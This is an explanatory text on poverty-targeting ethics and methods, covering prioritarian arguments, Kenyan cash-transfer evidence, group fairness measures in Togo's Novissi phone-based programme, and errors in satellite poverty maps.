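The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a similar choice within a family, and Derek Parfit later added numbers. A parent can move to a city, where a sick child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where a healthy child would flourish. In the city, the healthy child's well-being is 20 and the sick child's is 10. In the suburb, the levels are 25 and 9. A utilitarian chooses the suburb because its total is 34, compared with 30 in the city, but leximin favours the city. Graduated priority can favour either. With the Atkinson function, the suburb is better at ρ = 1 and the city is very slightly better at ρ = 2.

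Parfit also distinguished priority from equality. A prioritarian cares about how badly off people are in absolute terms, and sees nothing bad in the gap between them in itself. Parfit compared this with altitude. People high up find it hard to breathe, and would even if nobody lived lower down. A prioritarian official would not count it as progress if a gap closed only because richer people had lost something.

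### From mild priority to absolute priority

The best-known argument for concentrating on the worst off comes from the philosopher John Rawls. He imagined people designing a society without knowing what place they would have in it, and thought they would guard against the worst place. He still put basic liberties and fair opportunities ahead of helping the worst off. Fleurbaey (2018), in *Priority to the furthest behind*, says most economists probably find a different answer more convincing. They imagine a designer with an equal chance of ending up in any position. Under standard decision theory, that designer should maximise expected value, which means giving every position equal weight.

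Fleurbaey thinks that two formal arguments do better than Rawls's. Each starts from a mild priority that few people would reject and ends with absolute priority. He developed the first with François Maniquet, and it has three premises:

1. Suppose two people have the same life plans, and one has more than the other of everything that matters. Narrowing the difference in any one of these things, by taking an amount from the better-off person and giving it to the other, is an improvement.
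2. It is an improvement when people's situations fit their own life plans better.
3. To judge a situation, it is enough to know which other situations each person considers better, worse or equally good. How people would rank those other situations among themselves is irrelevant.

Fleurbaey considers the third premise the weakest and calls it "more a matter of convenience", since it reduces the information that an evaluator needs. He defends it by noting that all practical methods of cost-benefit analysis satisfy it, which shows that the premise is useful but not that it is morally right. Someone who finds absolute priority implausible could reasonably reject this premise.

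The second argument, which he developed with Bertil Tungodden, assumes that well-being can be measured on a single scale:

1. Reducing inequality in well-being is an improvement.
2. Negligible gains to well-off people cannot justify a substantial sacrifice by someone badly off, however many people gain. For instance, cutting one person's income from $5,000 a year to $300 for life cannot be justified by giving a single cent to everyone who has more than $50,000.
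3. The evaluation depends only on the statistical distribution of well-being, not on the number of people.

An informal version with invented numbers shows how these lead to absolute priority. In it, yearly income stands for well-being, and a billion people have $300 and another billion have $60,000.

- By the second premise, it is worth taking a cent from every rich person to raise one poor person to $5,000.
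- By the first premise, it is better still to share that person's gain of $4,700 among all the poor, who each get a tiny fraction of a cent.
- After 100,000 rounds of this, every rich person has lost $1,000 and every poor person has gained 47 cents.
- By the third premise, the same holds in a world with one rich person and one poor person. It is therefore worth taking $1,000 from the first to give the second 47 cents.

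With a larger starting population, the poor person's gain could be as small as one likes.

Here too, Fleurbaey sees the third premise as a matter of convenience. He adds that most methods of evaluation satisfy it and violate the second premise instead. Graduated priority is one of these methods. With the Atkinson function at ρ = 1, one person's fall from $5,000 to $300 is outweighed if about 14 million people on $50,000 each gain a cent a year. At ρ = 2, it takes about 780 million people. A stronger priority raises the number required, but some number is always enough. The second premise is at least as open to dispute as the third, because a supporter of graduated priority can accept that very large numbers of tiny gains eventually outweigh a severe loss.

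Ignoring how many people benefit also has a drawback. Suppose one household lives on 20 and a thousand others live on 25, and a programme can raise either the first to 21 or all the others to 90. Absolute priority requires it to help the single household, although a designer with an equal chance of being in any of these households would have a 99.9% chance of gaining from the other option. Fleurbaey ends his review of the arguments by endorsing a "strong priority" for the furthest behind, a weaker claim than the one his two proofs support.

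### Weighting a model's errors

Recall, like the headcount, counts each poor household once, so it falls by the same amount whether a model misses the household at 95 or the one at 20. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) uses recall to measure the value of a prediction system, although its aim is to help governments find the people in greatest need.

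An analyst can correct this by counting each household according to the good that a payment would have done there:

*weighted recall = gains for the poor households selected ÷ gains if all poor households were selected*

If each payment is 10 units and gain is measured by the reduction in the squared gap, paying the three households produces gains of 25, 700 and 1,500. Missing only the household at 95 lowers weighted recall to 99%, while missing only the household at 20 lowers it to 33%.

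Most models identify the very poor more easily than the nearly non-poor, even when they aren't designed to. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give a formula for a simple case in which outcomes and errors follow a normal distribution. If a model explains a quarter of the variation in outcomes and the programme can select a fifth of the population, someone exactly at the edge of the poorest fifth has about a 31% chance of selection. For someone at the first percentile, the chance is about 64%, so the programme would still miss more than a third of people at that level.

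Uncertainty about a household's consumption also matters. Adler and Norheim explain that a prioritarian can handle uncertainty by taking the expected value of *W*. Suppose a model predicts consumption of 60 for two households. One is certainly at 60, and the other is equally likely to be at 20 or at 100. Ten more units would reduce the squared gap by 700 for the first household and by an expected 750 for the second, so the second should come first. A list sorted by predicted consumption would rank them equally. Leximin is harder to use here because it doesn't give outcomes numerical scores from which an analyst could calculate an expected value.

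A programme can also miss fewer people by selecting more people overall. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested this on records of German jobseekers, using a model that explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. To reach three quarters of the highest-risk jobseekers, the employment service would have to select a share of jobseekers about 25 percentage points larger than the high-risk group. They found that at this accuracy, adding places usually helped more than an equal-sized improvement in the model, before accounting for costs.

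They assume that selecting someone who is not in need does no harm. This is reasonable for a service that only screens people, if it has the capacity. It is not true of a cash programme that divides a fixed budget equally, because each person included by mistake makes everyone's payment smaller.

Dietrich and colleagues take this into account. They built proxy means tests from household surveys in Malawi and Tanzania and simulated a programme with a budget of one unit of money per truly poor household. The programme split this budget equally among the households the test classified as poor. They then calculated how far social welfare, measured with the Atkinson function, fell short of the level under perfect targeting.

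In Malawi, a machine-learning model was slightly more accurate than an ordinary linear regression, explaining 62% of the variation in consumption rather than 58% and classifying 81% of households correctly rather than 80%. But it caused a larger loss of welfare once the simulation included a preference for redistribution. The main cause was the size of the payments, not how poor the missed households were. Most of the difference disappeared when Dietrich and colleagues had both models select the same share of households.

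The Tanzanian results show the effect of payment size more clearly. One test used consumption data from diaries, and another used data from interviews in which people had to remember what they had consumed. Interviewees tend to leave things out, so the second test overestimated poverty. Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2023) give the error counts in the working-paper version of their study. Among 300 test households, of which 118 were poor, the results were:

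| | Diary-based test | Interview-based test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor households selected | 75 | 93 |
| Non-poor households selected | 42 | 66 |
| Recall | 64% | 79% |
| Payment per household, in units | 1.01 | 0.74 |
| Share of money reaching the poor | 64% | 58% |

The interview-based test had much better recall, but its welfare loss was up to five percentage points larger. When a programme splits a fixed budget equally among recipients, the share of the money that reaches the poor equals precision, so precision matters even to someone who cares only about the poor.

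Programmers could build a welfare function into a model's training, but Dietrich and colleagues note that they would then have to set the degree of inequality aversion beforehand. That choice is a political judgement that few people outside the project would see being made.

### When the poorest gain least

All these calculations assume that a payment of a given size raises every household's consumption by the same amount. But the poorest households might lack the labour, skills or access to credit they would need to make the most of the money. Aid programmes would then have to choose between the poorest households and those that would gain the most. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022), a study of cash transfers in rural Kenya, compares this choice to triage, in which doctors with limited supplies must choose between the sickest patients and those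 most likely to recover.

GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, gave households in Siaya County about $1,000 each, or 75% of average yearly household spending. Eligible households had thatched roofs and made up 35–40% of the population. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages received the transfers, and interviewed households again 9 to 31 months after the scheduled start. Their analysis covers 4,749 eligible households.

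They used 16 characteristics typical of a proxy means test, such as household size, livestock and widowhood, to predict how poor each household would be without the transfer and how much it would gain from one. To avoid overstating the model's accuracy, they predicted each household's outcomes using only data on other households. They then compared the half predicted to be most deprived with the half predicted to gain most. For consumption, only 26% of the households in the half predicted to gain most were also in the half predicted to be most deprived.

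The table gives the measured results in dollars adjusted for purchasing power. Levels are per person, and gains are per household.

| | Level without aid: most deprived half | Level without aid: highest-gain half | Gain from aid: most deprived half | Gain from aid: highest-gain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 503 | 911 | 247 | 405 |
| Assets | 53 | 336 | 154 | 188 |
| Income | 170 | 323 | 79 | 94 |

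The half of households that benefited most from aid gained 64% more in consumption, but they were already much better off. Household size was the strongest predictor of both how well off a household was without aid and how much it gained from aid. Larger households had more per person and also gained more, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business.

The evidence for unequal gains is strongest for consumption and weak for assets and income. The researchers tested whether the transfers could have had the same effect on everyone, and could rule this out only for consumption. Even for consumption, their preferred 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 268 in favour of the highest-gain half to 31 in favour of the most deprived half, so it includes zero.

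Haushofer and colleagues then asked whom a planner should pay. They used a welfare function that gives more weight to poorer households, and varied the strength of that priority. When the outcome was consumption, the planner preferred the half of households with the highest gains to the most deprived half until the priority for the poor became very strong. The same function can describe attitudes to risk. At the point where the planner's preference switches, it corresponds to someone who would accept a sure $36 in place of an even chance of $100 or nothing. With the strongest priority they tested, the planner preferred the most deprived half to the highest-gain half, but if free to choose any group, would still give 64% of the places to households outside the most deprived half. In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that targeting deprivation alone is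 unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

The group averages do not support such a firm conclusion. With the Atkinson function at ρ = 1, an extra dollar for someone at 503 counts 1.8 times as much as one for someone at 911. That is slightly more than the 1.64 ratio between the two groups' gains, so a planner who saw only the averages would slightly favour the most deprived half. The published conclusion depends on predicted gains for individual households, which are much harder to estimate.

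Absolute priority puts the poorest first however much others would gain, as long as the poorest benefit at all. In Kenya they clearly did, as the most deprived half gained 61% as much consumption as the half with the largest gains. In the worked example, by contrast, the remote household got only 40% of what its neighbour would have received.

Further evidence suggests that governments would struggle to target by benefit. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) used five randomised trials, including one of large grants to very poor families in India, to compare targeting by need with targeting by predicted benefit. They first simulated a planner who estimated benefits accurately by using outcomes that nobody would know in advance. Targeting by benefit did better in all five trials. Where it had an advantage, a policymaker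 would typically prefer targeting by need only if they valued the welfare of someone at the 75th percentile of need at least 4.5 times as much as that of someone at the 25th.

Most of this advantage disappeared with predictions that a real programme could make. Only the Tennessee trial of class sizes gave statistically significant evidence for targeting by benefit. In the Indian trial, targeting by need did at least as well even without extra weight on the poor. Haushofer and colleagues found a related problem in Kenya, where ordinary regression, the standard method for proxy means tests, predicted more than twice the gain in consumption that the households it selected for payment actually made.

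The Kenyan results also depend on what counts as a gain. On an index of food security, based on questions such as how often people skipped meals, the most deprived half gained as much as the highest-gain half. The researchers trust this index less because it reflects food per person, while every household received the same sum regardless of size. Total spending on food rose about twice as much in the highest-gain half as in the most deprived half. But if the aim is to prevent hunger, food per person is arguably more relevant.

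Haushofer and colleagues warn that paying the people who gain most could deepen existing inequalities. Widow-headed households and those with few working-age adults gained less from the cash, and the same might be true of groups that face discrimination. Such households may need larger or longer-lasting payments, or a different kind of help. A one-off grant to invest is of limited use to an elderly widow who cannot work, but a regular pension could raise her consumption every month.

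## Measuring whether groups are treated fairly

A programme can follow a well-chosen priority rule and still serve some groups much worse than others. Governments promised to meet the goals for "all segments of society", so analysts also need to compare a model's errors between groups, for example between women and men or between a small ethnic group and a large one. They use group fairness measures, statistics that compare how a model treats two or more groups.

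### Four measures

Researchers have proposed many such measures. Four are particularly relevant to aid:

- **Equal selection rates:** the programme selects the same share of each group. Computer scientists call this demographic parity.
- **Equal exclusion error rates:** the programme misses the same share of the poor in each group, so recall is equal too.
- **Equal precision:** among the households selected, the same share are truly poor in each group.
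- **Equal average error in rank:** no group comes out too high or too low on the list, on average. An analyst ranks all households from poorest to richest, subtracts each one's true rank from its predicted rank, and divides by the number of households. If the 100th poorest of 2,000 households comes out 300th, its error is +0.10. A group with a positive average appears richer than it is and will tend to lose places. The errors always average zero over the whole population, so if one group comes out too rich, another must come out too poor.

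In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, a paper on algorithms that distribute resources such as loans and healthcare, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) report that many researchers want groups to have equal rates of favourable decisions or equal error rates. A third common proposal is to exclude protected traits, such as ethnicity and gender, from the model.

A programme can be fair by one of the first three measures and unfair by another. In an invented example, a programme has 400 places for a town and a village, which together have 400 poor households.

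| | Town | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly poor | 100 | 300 |
| Selected | 150 | 250 |
| Selected and truly poor | 70 | 210 |
| Selection rate | 15% | 25% |
| Exclusion error rate | 30% | 30% |
| Precision | 47% | 84% |
| Share of the non-poor who are selected | 9% | 6% |

A poor household has the same 70% chance of selection in both places. But the selection rates differ, and so does precision, since more than half of the town's payments go to households that are not poor.

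Equal selection rates would give the town and the village 200 of the 400 slots each. Even a perfect model would then pay at least 100 non-poor households in the town and turn away at least 100 poor ones in the village. Equal selection rates make sense for a benefit that everyone needs equally, but they are a bad guide for poverty aid when one group is much poorer than another. Unequal precision is a more reasonable complaint because it shows where money goes to people who don't need it, but it does not mean that poor people in one place are less likely to be selected than those in the other.

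### Why the measures conflict

Suppose officials try to equalise everything by moving 100 places from the town to the village. They take the places from the 100 lowest-ranked households selected in the town and give them to the next 100 households on the village's list. In each of these two sets, 35 households are poor.

| | Town | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 50 | 350 |
| Selected and truly poor | 35 | 245 |
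| Precision | 70% | 70% |
| Exclusion error rate | 65% | 18% |

The programme still reaches 280 poor households, and precision is now equal. But the exclusion error rate in the town has more than doubled.

The conflict is general. Let *p* be the share of a group that is poor, *r* the recall and *q* the precision. In a group of *N* households, the programme selects *rpN* poor ones. These make up a share *q* of everyone selected, so it must also select *rpN(1 − q)/q* households that are not poor. Dividing by the number of non-poor households, *(1 − p)N*, gives the share of the non-poor who get aid:

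*f = r × (1 − q)/q × p/(1 − p)*

If two groups have the same recall and precision, the first two factors are the same for both. The last factor is 0.11 in the town and 0.43 in the village, so *f* has to be almost four times as high in the village. The two groups can have the same *f* only if the programme makes no inclusion errors (*q* = 1) or finds no poor people (*r* = 0). So when poverty rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a programme cannot equalise exclusion errors, precision and the share of the non-poor who get aid all at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published a similar theorem in 2017 for models that give each person a risk score.

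Equal selection rates are even harder to combine with the other criteria. A group's selection rate is *rp/q*, its recall times its poverty rate divided by its precision. If recall and precision are the same across groups, selection rates must be proportional to poverty rates, even with a perfect model.

An official therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most. For aid to the poor, the strongest case is for equal exclusion error rates, because these rates measure how often the programme leaves out people it exists to help.

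### The Novissi study

Aiken and colleagues tested the fairness of Togo's Novissi programme in a 2022 *Nature* article. Their data come from surveys and phone records from 2018 to 2020, so the results describe an emergency programme early in the pandemic.

The government launched Novissi on 8 April 2020 for informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé. It checked eligibility against a voter register, updated in late 2019, that listed each voter's home area and occupation. People applied by dialling in from any mobile phone, and the system recorded 4.4 million attempts on the first day. Women received 12,250 CFA francs a month (about $22.50) and men 10,500 (about $20), for three months. The government paid roughly 510,000 people in this phase.

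For the rural phase, the government worked with GiveDirectly and opened the programme to the 100 poorest cantons on the satellite map. Subscribers there were eligible if the phone model predicted consumption below $1.25 a day.

To make that prediction, the researchers computed between 857 and 1,042 features of each subscriber's phone use, such as the number of contacts, the distance between the towers used and the size of mobile money transfers. They trained the model using gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it. For the rural phase, they trained it on a telephone survey of 8,915 subscribers. They completed interviews for only 35% of the phone numbers they sampled, and reweighted the answers to compensate.

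Much of the model's information was geographic. Features that recorded only where people made their calls gave a correlation of 0.35 with surveyed poverty, compared with 0.41 for all the features. This matters for fairness where ethnic groups live in different regions, because the model may rank a poor member of a group from a richer region as better off than they are.

#### The alternatives

Aiken and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing the same number of people. The table shows the share of the poorest 29% that each method missed, first in the 100 rural cantons and then in a hypothetical nationwide programme. Both tests cover only people with phones.

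| Method | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers (the original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Asset index | 70% | 46% |
| Poverty probability index | not tested | 40% |
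| Proxy means test | not tested | 37% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |

According to the article's summary, the phone model made 4–21% fewer exclusion errors than targeting by area, and 9–35% more than methods that need a household registry. These are relative differences. The 21%, for example, is the fall from 67% to 53% in the rural programme, or 14 percentage points.

Togo had no such registry in 2020, so the asset index, the poverty probability index and the proxy means test were not real options. The figure for the proxy means test also overstates how well it would work in practice, because the researchers built and tested the formula on the same survey, without the usual gap of several years. The original rule did worse than a lottery at finding the poorest, but the government meant it to help people whom the lockdown had stopped from working.

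In the rural test, targeting by prefecture worked better than targeting by canton, even though cantons are much smaller and smaller areas normally allow more precise targeting. One likely reason is that the reference measure was a proxy means test score calculated partly from the household's prefecture.

#### The fairness tests

The researchers compared groups by gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, number of children and marital status. They also tested a combined category of vulnerable people, meaning anyone who was female, over 60, disabled or single, or who had more than five children.

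They measured the error in rank and a version of the selection rate that allows for differences in poverty. The second measure is the share of a group that a method selects, minus the share that is truly among the poorest 29%. In the invented example, it is +5 points for the town and −5 for the village. A programme that scored zero for both groups would give the town 100 places and the village 300.

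The phone model did not rank women systematically too high or too low, and it produced no significant exclusion errors for particular ethnic groups, religions, age groups or types of household. Accuracy differed slightly between groups. None of the methods achieved perfect parity, though none was designed to treat groups differently. Choosing areas, the government's main alternative, produced the largest gaps, so on this evidence the phone model was fairer between groups.

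Both measures, however, let opposite errors cancel out. The second equals a group's inclusion errors minus its exclusion errors, divided by the size of the group. If 30 people in a group of 100 are poor and a programme selects 30 of the others instead, the group gets a perfect score of zero even though the programme excludes every poor member. The researchers also plotted the spread of rank errors in each group, which partly guards against this, but comparing exclusion error rates would have been more direct.

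The tests also classified households by the characteristics of the household head, because the researchers had to use the national household survey when the telephone survey had not collected all the necessary details. A woman in a household headed by a man was therefore counted under male-headed households. The tests covered only the 4,171 of 6,171 households that gave a phone number with recent activity.

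### Who could not enrol in Novissi

A person with no access to a phone and SIM card could not receive Novissi, whichever way the government chose recipients, and neither could anyone who was not a registered voter. The other barriers were lower, but they affected more people. Aiken and colleagues estimate how many people got past each one:

| Step | Share who passed it |
|---|---|
| Being a registered voter | 83–98% of adults |
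| Having a phone | 50% of rural individuals, 85% of all households |
| Having used the SIM card recently enough to get a score | 72–97% of registrants |
| Trying to register | 35–46% of those who could |
| Completing the registration | 72% of those who tried |
| Being selected by the model | 47% of the poorest 29% |

Multiplying these shares would exaggerate the losses because the steps overlap. For example, someone without a voter card may also be less likely to have a phone. Among poor people who had a voter card and managed to register, the model found 61%, not 47%.

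Registration was a larger obstacle than the model. Only about 154,000 people completed it, in an area with about 529,000 voters. It required basic reading and took four attempts on average.

Phone ownership differed between men and women much more than the model's errors did. In rural Togo, 71% of men owned a phone but only 33% of women did. Suppose the model finds 47% of poor phone owners of either sex, poor men and women own phones at the same rates as other men and women, and only owners can enrol. The programme would then reach 33% of poor rural men and 16% of poor rural women, although a fairness test limited to phone owners would show no difference. In practice the gap may have been narrower, because several people could register their own SIM cards on one phone. Households that gave the surveyors no phone number were also poorer, consuming an average of $1.75 per person per day, compared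 with $2.56 for those that gave one.

### Later evaluations of phone-based targeting

*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) tested a model based on mobile phone data on households in Afghanistan that a government programme had classified as ultra-poor or not. In the journal version, Aiken and colleagues (2023) report that the model was nearly as accurate as assets or consumption at identifying the ultra-poor among phone owners. When they added households without phones, the model stayed accurate if they counted all of those households as ultra-poor, but did badly if they counted them as ineligible. Officials still have to decide how to classify households they have no data on, and in this study that decision mattered more than the choice of model.

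In the Afghan study, the ultra-poor households that each method missed tended to have better food security and psychological well-being than those it found, which is reassuring for a programme meant to reach the worst off. The phone, asset and consumption methods misclassified the same households only slightly more often than chance would predict, so a programme that combined them might avoid excluding the same people every time. Tan and colleagues report that a combined model, given a random ultra-poor household and a random other household, would rank the pair correctly 78% of the time.

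More recent work has mostly tested how general the Togo results are. The November 2025 version of *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* uses data from Togo and Bangladesh, and also tests the judgement of local communities. Proxy means tests are again the most accurate method, while phone models are more cost-effective at large scale. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026) used data from four countries and found that phone records predict lasting poverty, such as low wealth, better than temporary hardship. A household that has just lost its income is therefore easier to miss than one that has been poor for years. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (September 2026) judged phone and satellite maps by how many of the poorest areas they identify. This test does not cover which households within those areas would be eligible.

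These headline results concern accuracy and cost, so they don't show whether the small group differences in Togo would recur elsewhere.

### Fairness in survey-based targeting

Proxy means tests affect far more people than phone models do, and they also produce unequal errors. Noriega Campero (2019), in *Human and artificial intelligence in decision systems for social development*, studied the targeting rules of two Latin American countries and found that machine-learning models could have extended coverage by nearly a million people without a bigger budget. But both the existing rules and the new models created disparities between groups.

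Noriega Campero and colleagues published this work in 2020 as *Algorithmic targeting of social policies*. As Aiken and colleagues summarise it, disagreements over which measure to equalise, which groups to favour and whether to allow positive discrimination lead to complicated compromises. Noriega Campero proposed software that different social institutions could use to design their own rules. In a later appeal for support, Noriega Campero wrote that the team had implemented such algorithms in Colombia, Costa Rica, Panama and Honduras, and that a simple change to a formula can add or remove hundreds of thousands of people.

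Equalising error rates usually reduces accuracy. To find as many poor households as possible, a programme should give each place to the household most likely to be poor, whatever its group. In the invented example, suppose the last 20 households selected in the town each have a 30% chance of being poor, while the next 20 in line in the village each have a 40% chance. Moving those 20 places to the village would find 282 poor households on average rather than 280, a gain of less than 1%. But the exclusion error rate, which was 30% in both places, would rise to 36% in the town and fall to 27% in the village.

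The loss of accuracy can be similarly small in practice. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, set separate cut-offs to equalise recall between groups and found that accuracy hardly fell. The loss will be larger if a model is much less informative about one group, because the programme then has to select many unlikely candidates from that group to find its poor members.

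A fairness test can also give the wrong result because the survey behind it is wrong. In the Malawian and Tanzanian data that Dietrich and colleagues analysed, proxy means tests were more likely to misclassify small poor households than large ones. Errors in reported consumption and formulas whose weights changed over time caused this, and they accounted for up to half of the welfare loss from targeting errors. If a survey records too little consumption for large households, they appear poorer than they are and push small households down the list for aid. A model that reproduced the survey perfectly would then pass every fairness test, because the analyst would be checking it against the same mistaken figures.

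### Equal errors and the pledge

Equal exclusion error rates come close to what governments promised for all segments of society, but they do little to fulfil the promise to reach the furthest behind. In the invented example, the programme misses 30 poor households in the town and 90 in the village, and these could be the poorest in each place. An analyst can check for this by calculating the exclusion error rate for the poorest tenth of each group, or by giving more weight to the poorest households when calculating each group's rate.

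Error rates can also become equal because one group is treated worse. Suppose a model misses 20% of the poor households in a town and 40% of those in a village. Officials could equalise the rates by removing another 20% of the town's poor households from the list and giving their places to households that aren't poor. The programme would then score perfectly on this measure, but a prioritarian would see only a loss, because some poor households lose their places and no poor household gains.

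*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) offers a way to avoid this. Its method first finds the Pareto optimal allocations, meaning those where no group could do better without another doing worse. It then picks the fairest of them, by whatever definition of fairness the planner adopts. The first step rules out dropping households when no one benefits. The planner also doesn't have to assign each group an explicit weight, which would be hard to justify to the public. But the method considers the welfare of whole groups, so it does not by itself protect the poorest people within a group.

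Taking places from a well-served group is easier to defend when poor people in another group gain them. There is some public support for this kind of trade-off, at least in the United States. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, studied online advertising for a welfare programme. Advertisers who sought the most enrolments per dollar reached disproportionately few Spanish speakers, because they cost more to reach. In a survey of 1,532 Americans, respondents generally preferred fewer total enrolments if more Spanish speakers could enrol.

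### Who chooses the groups

Group fairness measures can detect inequalities only between the groups someone has chosen to compare. The Togo researchers tested seven traits, which cover many of the categories by which governments agreed to break down data in the 2030 Agenda. They left out migration status and location, although Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock found that the accuracy of satellite maps differs between urban and rural areas. Few lists of protected traits include household size, but Dietrich and colleagues think it deserves attention because children have no control over the size of the family they are born into.

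Broad categories can also hide unfair treatment of smaller groups. The Togo study compared four named ethnic groups, the Ewé, Kabyè, Kotokoli and Moba, and put everyone else, 47% of the population, into a single category called "other". If the model had been less accurate for one small group within that category, the category's average might not have shown it.

Noriega Campero proposes letting institutions choose the groups themselves. A disability agency, for example, knows which distinctions matter to the people it serves, but groups with no institution to represent them may be left off the list. A fixed minimum list, taken from the 2030 Agenda or national discrimination law, would reduce that risk, and institutions could still add to it. Such a list is useful only where surveys record who belongs to which group, and many surveys do not.

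### When disadvantages overlap

A model can treat women and men equally, and treat a majority and a minority equally, while failing people who belong to particular combinations. In this invented example, each of the four categories has 100 poor households:

| Poor households missed | Headed by men | Headed by women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60 | 20 | 80 of 200 |
| Minority | 20 | 60 | 80 of 200 |
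| Both | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

The exclusion error rate is 40% for households headed by men, households headed by women, the ethnic majority and the ethnic minority. An analyst who tests gender and ethnicity separately will find no disparity, but the programme misses 60% of poor minority households headed by women.

Some evaluators do examine combinations of categories. *Equity and Cash Transfers in Brazil Colombia Mexico* (2026), by the US research organisation AIR, compares people who receive cash transfers with those who do not. In Mexico, indigenous and rural people were well represented among recipients, but households headed by women were under-represented. AIR's earlier report on Mexico (2025) breaks down exclusion errors for indigenous and woman-headed households by both poverty and education. This breakdown can show, for instance, whether a group's high coverage extends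 to its poorest and least educated members.

Groups defined by several traits at once soon become very small, which makes their error rates hard to estimate precisely. In the Togo survey, about 5% of the 4,171 households, or roughly 209, were Moba. If women headed 23% of these, as in the whole sample, that leaves 48. If 43% of those were among the poorest, the same share as for all Moba households, about 21 remain. With a true exclusion error rate of 50%, an estimate from 21 households would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for the roughly 900 poor households headed by men. Reducing the margin for poor Moba households headed by women to 5 points would have required a survey of about 78,000 households.

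Testing every combination of seven yes-or-no traits would mean 128 comparisons, and at the usual 5% significance level, about six would look unfair by chance alone. A more practical approach is to choose a few combinations beforehand, on the advice of people who know where discrimination occurs, and interview extra households from those groups. Until those interviews are done, a report that finds no significant difference for a very small group should give the margin of error, because the sample may be too small to detect even a large gap.

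### Separate cut-offs for different groups

The simplest way to correct unequal errors between groups is to give each group its own cut-off. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the errors are unequal.

Sometimes a model is systematically wrong about a group. Suppose it overestimates the consumption of fishing households by $0.30 a day. If the cut-off is $1.90 for everyone, a fishing household qualifies only if it truly lives on less than $1.60. Raising the cut-off for fishing households to $2.20 applies the same real standard to all. The only fair objection seems to be doubt about whether the $0.30 is right. Leaving out group membership would keep the bias in place, and the Togo results show that ignoring group traits does not produce equal treatment.

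The harder case is a model that is right on average about both groups but has a higher exclusion error rate in one. To equalise the rates in the town and the village, officials had to pay town households with a 30% chance of being poor and turn away village households with a 40% chance. A villager could reasonably object to losing a place to someone who is probably better off. A poor household in the town could reply that, without the adjustment, its chance of being missed would rise from 30% to 36% just because of where it lives.

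If poor households in the village and the town are equally poor, the promise to reach the furthest behind first favours giving the place to the villager, who is more likely to be poor. The case for the town is stronger if its missed households live in deeper poverty, or if they are hard for the model to identify because past discrimination has kept them out of the data.

Separate cut-offs also require officials to record each applicant's group. Recording ethnicity or religion can be dangerous, and people may misstate their group to qualify. Recording sex is less contentious, and Novissi openly paid women more than men, though it applied the same eligibility rule to both.

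Governments can avoid asking about ethnicity by dividing programme places among areas. When Togo's government opened the rural phase to 100 cantons, it wanted to reach the poorest villages without concentrating too heavily on particular regions. But area quotas don't help a poor minority household in a district where most people are better off and belong to the majority.

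## Systematic errors in satellite poverty maps

A government that divides programme places among areas needs to know which areas are poor, and a satellite map may be its only recent source. If the map makes rural areas look richer than they are, those areas will lose aid before anyone assesses individual households. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, who warned that such maps might conflict with the Leave No One Behind principle, tested them for such errors in ten countries. They compared urban and rural areas because satellite models rely heavily on signs of urbanisation, and because urban and rural populations often differ in traits such as race, age and religion.

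### A test in ten countries

Household surveys in Colombia, Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines supplied an average asset index for between 1,100 and 4,900 villages and neighbourhoods per country. The researchers built a similar index for municipalities in Mexico, and used household income for areas of the United States and estimated consumption for villages and towns in India. They used each survey's own labels to decide which places were urban.

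The satellite images date from 2019 and come in squares about 1 km wide. Software passed small filters with random patterns over each square and recorded how strongly each pattern appeared, which produced 4,000 numbers, or features. Nobody designs these filters to pick out roofs or roads, so the same features can serve for many prediction tasks. The researchers averaged the features over each place and fitted a ridge regression, which predicts wealth *ŷ* as a weighted sum of the features and chooses the weights *w* to minimise:

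*Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σwⱼ²*

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a model with 4,000 features could easily fit accidents in the training data.

The researchers repeated the training and testing with 100 random splits of the data and averaged the results. They also simulated an aid programme for the poorest 20% of places, and compared the places it would select using the map with those it would select using the survey data.

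### Accuracy within town and countryside

The maps ranked places fairly well across whole countries but less well when only urban or only rural places were compared. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the map and the survey put places in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Each range covers the ten countries.

| | Whole country | Urban places only | Rural places only |
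|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the survey | 0.71–0.83 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.40–0.82 |
| Recall for the poorest 20% | 54–71% | 46–65% | 38–73% |

A lottery would have a recall of 20%. The maps were more accurate among rural places than among urban ones in seven countries, and the reverse was true in Colombia, Peru and the United States.

Part of the drop in correlation occurs because restricting the analysis to urban or rural areas removes the difference between them. With less variation to explain, errors of the same size change the ranking more. The drop still matters to officials who work in only one kind of area, because a programme confined to one city, like the emergency transfers in Kinshasa, gains nothing from a model's ability to tell a city from a village.

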